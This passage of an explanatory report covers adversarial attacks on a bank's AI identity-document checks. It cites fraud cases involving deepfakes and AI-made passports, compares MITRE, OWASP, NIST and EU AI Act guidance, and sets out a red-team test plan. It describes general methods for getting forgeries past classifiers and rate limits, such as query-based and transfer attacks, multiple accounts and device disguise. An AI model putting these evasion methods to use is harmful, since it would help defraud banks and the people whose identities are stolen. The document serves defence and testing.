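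Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers measure the wrong things when they estimate the time and money that attacks and defences take. They examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

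Counting the forger's labour can change the bank's figures considerably. A forger needs 1 ÷ p tries per success on average, so if each try takes $5 worth of work, the cost per success rises by $5 ÷ p. With two correlated models, this would raise the cost of an accepted forgery from $101 to $217. Generating images automatically would remove much of the extra cost.

Recent fraud cases also used simple methods and cheap tools. In the Indian case, NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that the gang took victims' photographs from social media and used consumer AI products to make the faces blink. The videos fooled a face check, which let the gang change the phone number linked to the victim's national identity record. According to Techlusive, some staff who operated the official equipment also helped for a commission, which a better image model at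 a bank would not have stopped.

A case in October 2026 is closer to the invented bank. *Indian and Pakistani men join hands in Canada to defraud banks* reports allegations by Pakistani investigators that a gang used AI-generated passports to open accounts at major Canadian banks from abroad. The gang allegedly used a browser that disguises the user's device, which would also defeat a cap on attempts per device, then used credit cards up to their limits and threw them away.

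Figures from Shufti, a company that sells identity checks, suggest that rate limits should count attempts per document as well as per account. Biometric Update's *Shufti pushes KYC beyond onboarding as coordinated identity fraud scales* lists the clues that linked separate fraud attempts. Reused documents accounted for 66% of the links, shared network addresses for 18% and shared devices for 17%. In banking, the most common fraud methods were replayed recordings and screenshots. A per-document limit would catch some of the document reuse, unless the forger changes the name and number each time.

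Like the incident database, these cases include only attacks that somebody noticed. A successful high-confidence forgery leaves no rejected document and no unusual traffic, so investigators may never learn how it worked. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that they can't yet prove that real attackers use these methods. The Gmail study shows that an optimised attack can sometimes be the easiest option, particularly when the model is public.

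More shared data would help settle the question. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a portal launched by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, through which trusted organisations, including several large banks, exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Until such evidence accumulates, the bank should spend first on stopping the replayed images and reused documents it already sees, and test for attacks it may be missing.

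### What guidance and the law ask for

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. The OWASP AI Exchange is similar but more detailed. Both are voluntary, as is the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only the systems the Act classes as high-risk. The table compares what these documents recommend or require with what a bank would still have to measure itself.

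| Source | What it asks for | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Caps on each user's queries, ensembles, less detailed outputs, detection of altered inputs, several kinds of sensor | How low the cap should be, and how far the models' errors are correlated |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Caps per user and overall, hidden confidence scores, detection of suspicious series of inputs | What a successful attack costs, and how many honest users the combined controls refuse |
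| NIST taxonomy | Tests against strong adaptive attackers | What success rate is acceptable for a particular system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | What level is appropriate, and how to test for it |

MITRE describes each measure in a sentence or two. It recommends ensembles because an attack that fools one model may not fool others. A bank could follow that advice with two nearly identical models, even though the same attack could fool both.

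OWASP comes closest to a calculation by telling operators to estimate how many queries an attack needs and work out how long a rate limit would delay it. Its example is 10,000 queries at one a minute, which take about 167 hours. It suggests that attackers who know nothing about the model need thousands of queries to cause a wrong decision, but that estimate is now too high for some image models. The newest label-only attack uses 180 queries, which take three hours at the same rate. OWASP also warns that people with several accounts can exceed the intended limit, and that rate limits don't affect transfer attacks.

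The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the change was still a proposal, lists Article 15 among the duties affected.

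Those dates may not matter for the invented bank's document check. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. It also excludes biometric systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The bank's credit-scoring model would therefore probably have to meet Article 15, but its document check probably would not.

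### Testing the whole system

Testing each defence separately would miss the errors tired reviewers make, the information a delayed answer reveals and the forgeries that fool both models. Nasr and colleagues tested the complete Gmail system and found that it blocked some files by their extension before they reached Magika, and sent files with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Their attack worked only after they removed the extension. They had Google's permission and sent the malicious file only to their own account.

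The tester also has to design the attack around the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks designed this way, which circumvented seven of nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference.

1. **Set the prices.** Estimate what an identity, a try and an hour of work cost a forger, and what an accepted forgery earns. These figures determine what success rate the bank can tolerate.
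2. **Copy the real conditions.** Test the complete system, including its caps, messages, delays and reviewers. Mix the test forgeries with ordinary documents, and don't tell the reviewers which are which.
3. **Inform the attackers but limit their access.** Tell the testers the threshold, the models' designs and the caps, but give them only the tries and answers that a real applicant would get.
4. **Use several attacks.** Include replayed images, blind retries, a query-based search, a transfer attack aimed at high confidence, and a flood of borderline documents. Let the testers change their approach after each result.
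5. **Count everything together.** Record accepted forgeries per identity, the money and hours spent, and whether a model or a person made the mistake. During the same test, measure how many honest applicants the bank refuses and how long they wait.
6. **Remove one defence at a time.** Repeat the test without the threshold, without the second model and with a looser cap. The change in cost per accepted forgery shows what each defence contributes, and the testers must redesign their attack for each version.

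The test has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. The bank would need about 660 independent tries with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 8% from one of 4.3% at the usual 5% significance level. If no forgery gets through in n independent tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3 ÷ n. The bank would therefore need about 470 failed forgeries in a row to show that the rate is below 0.64%, the figure for independent models.

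Those numbers apply only to the attacks that the testers tried. The bank should repeat the test when it changes a model, when a country issues a new passport, and when a new attack appears. Between tests, it can audit a random sample of accepted documents. Of these checks, only the audit can find a forgery that the models accept with high confidence and that nobody thought to test for.
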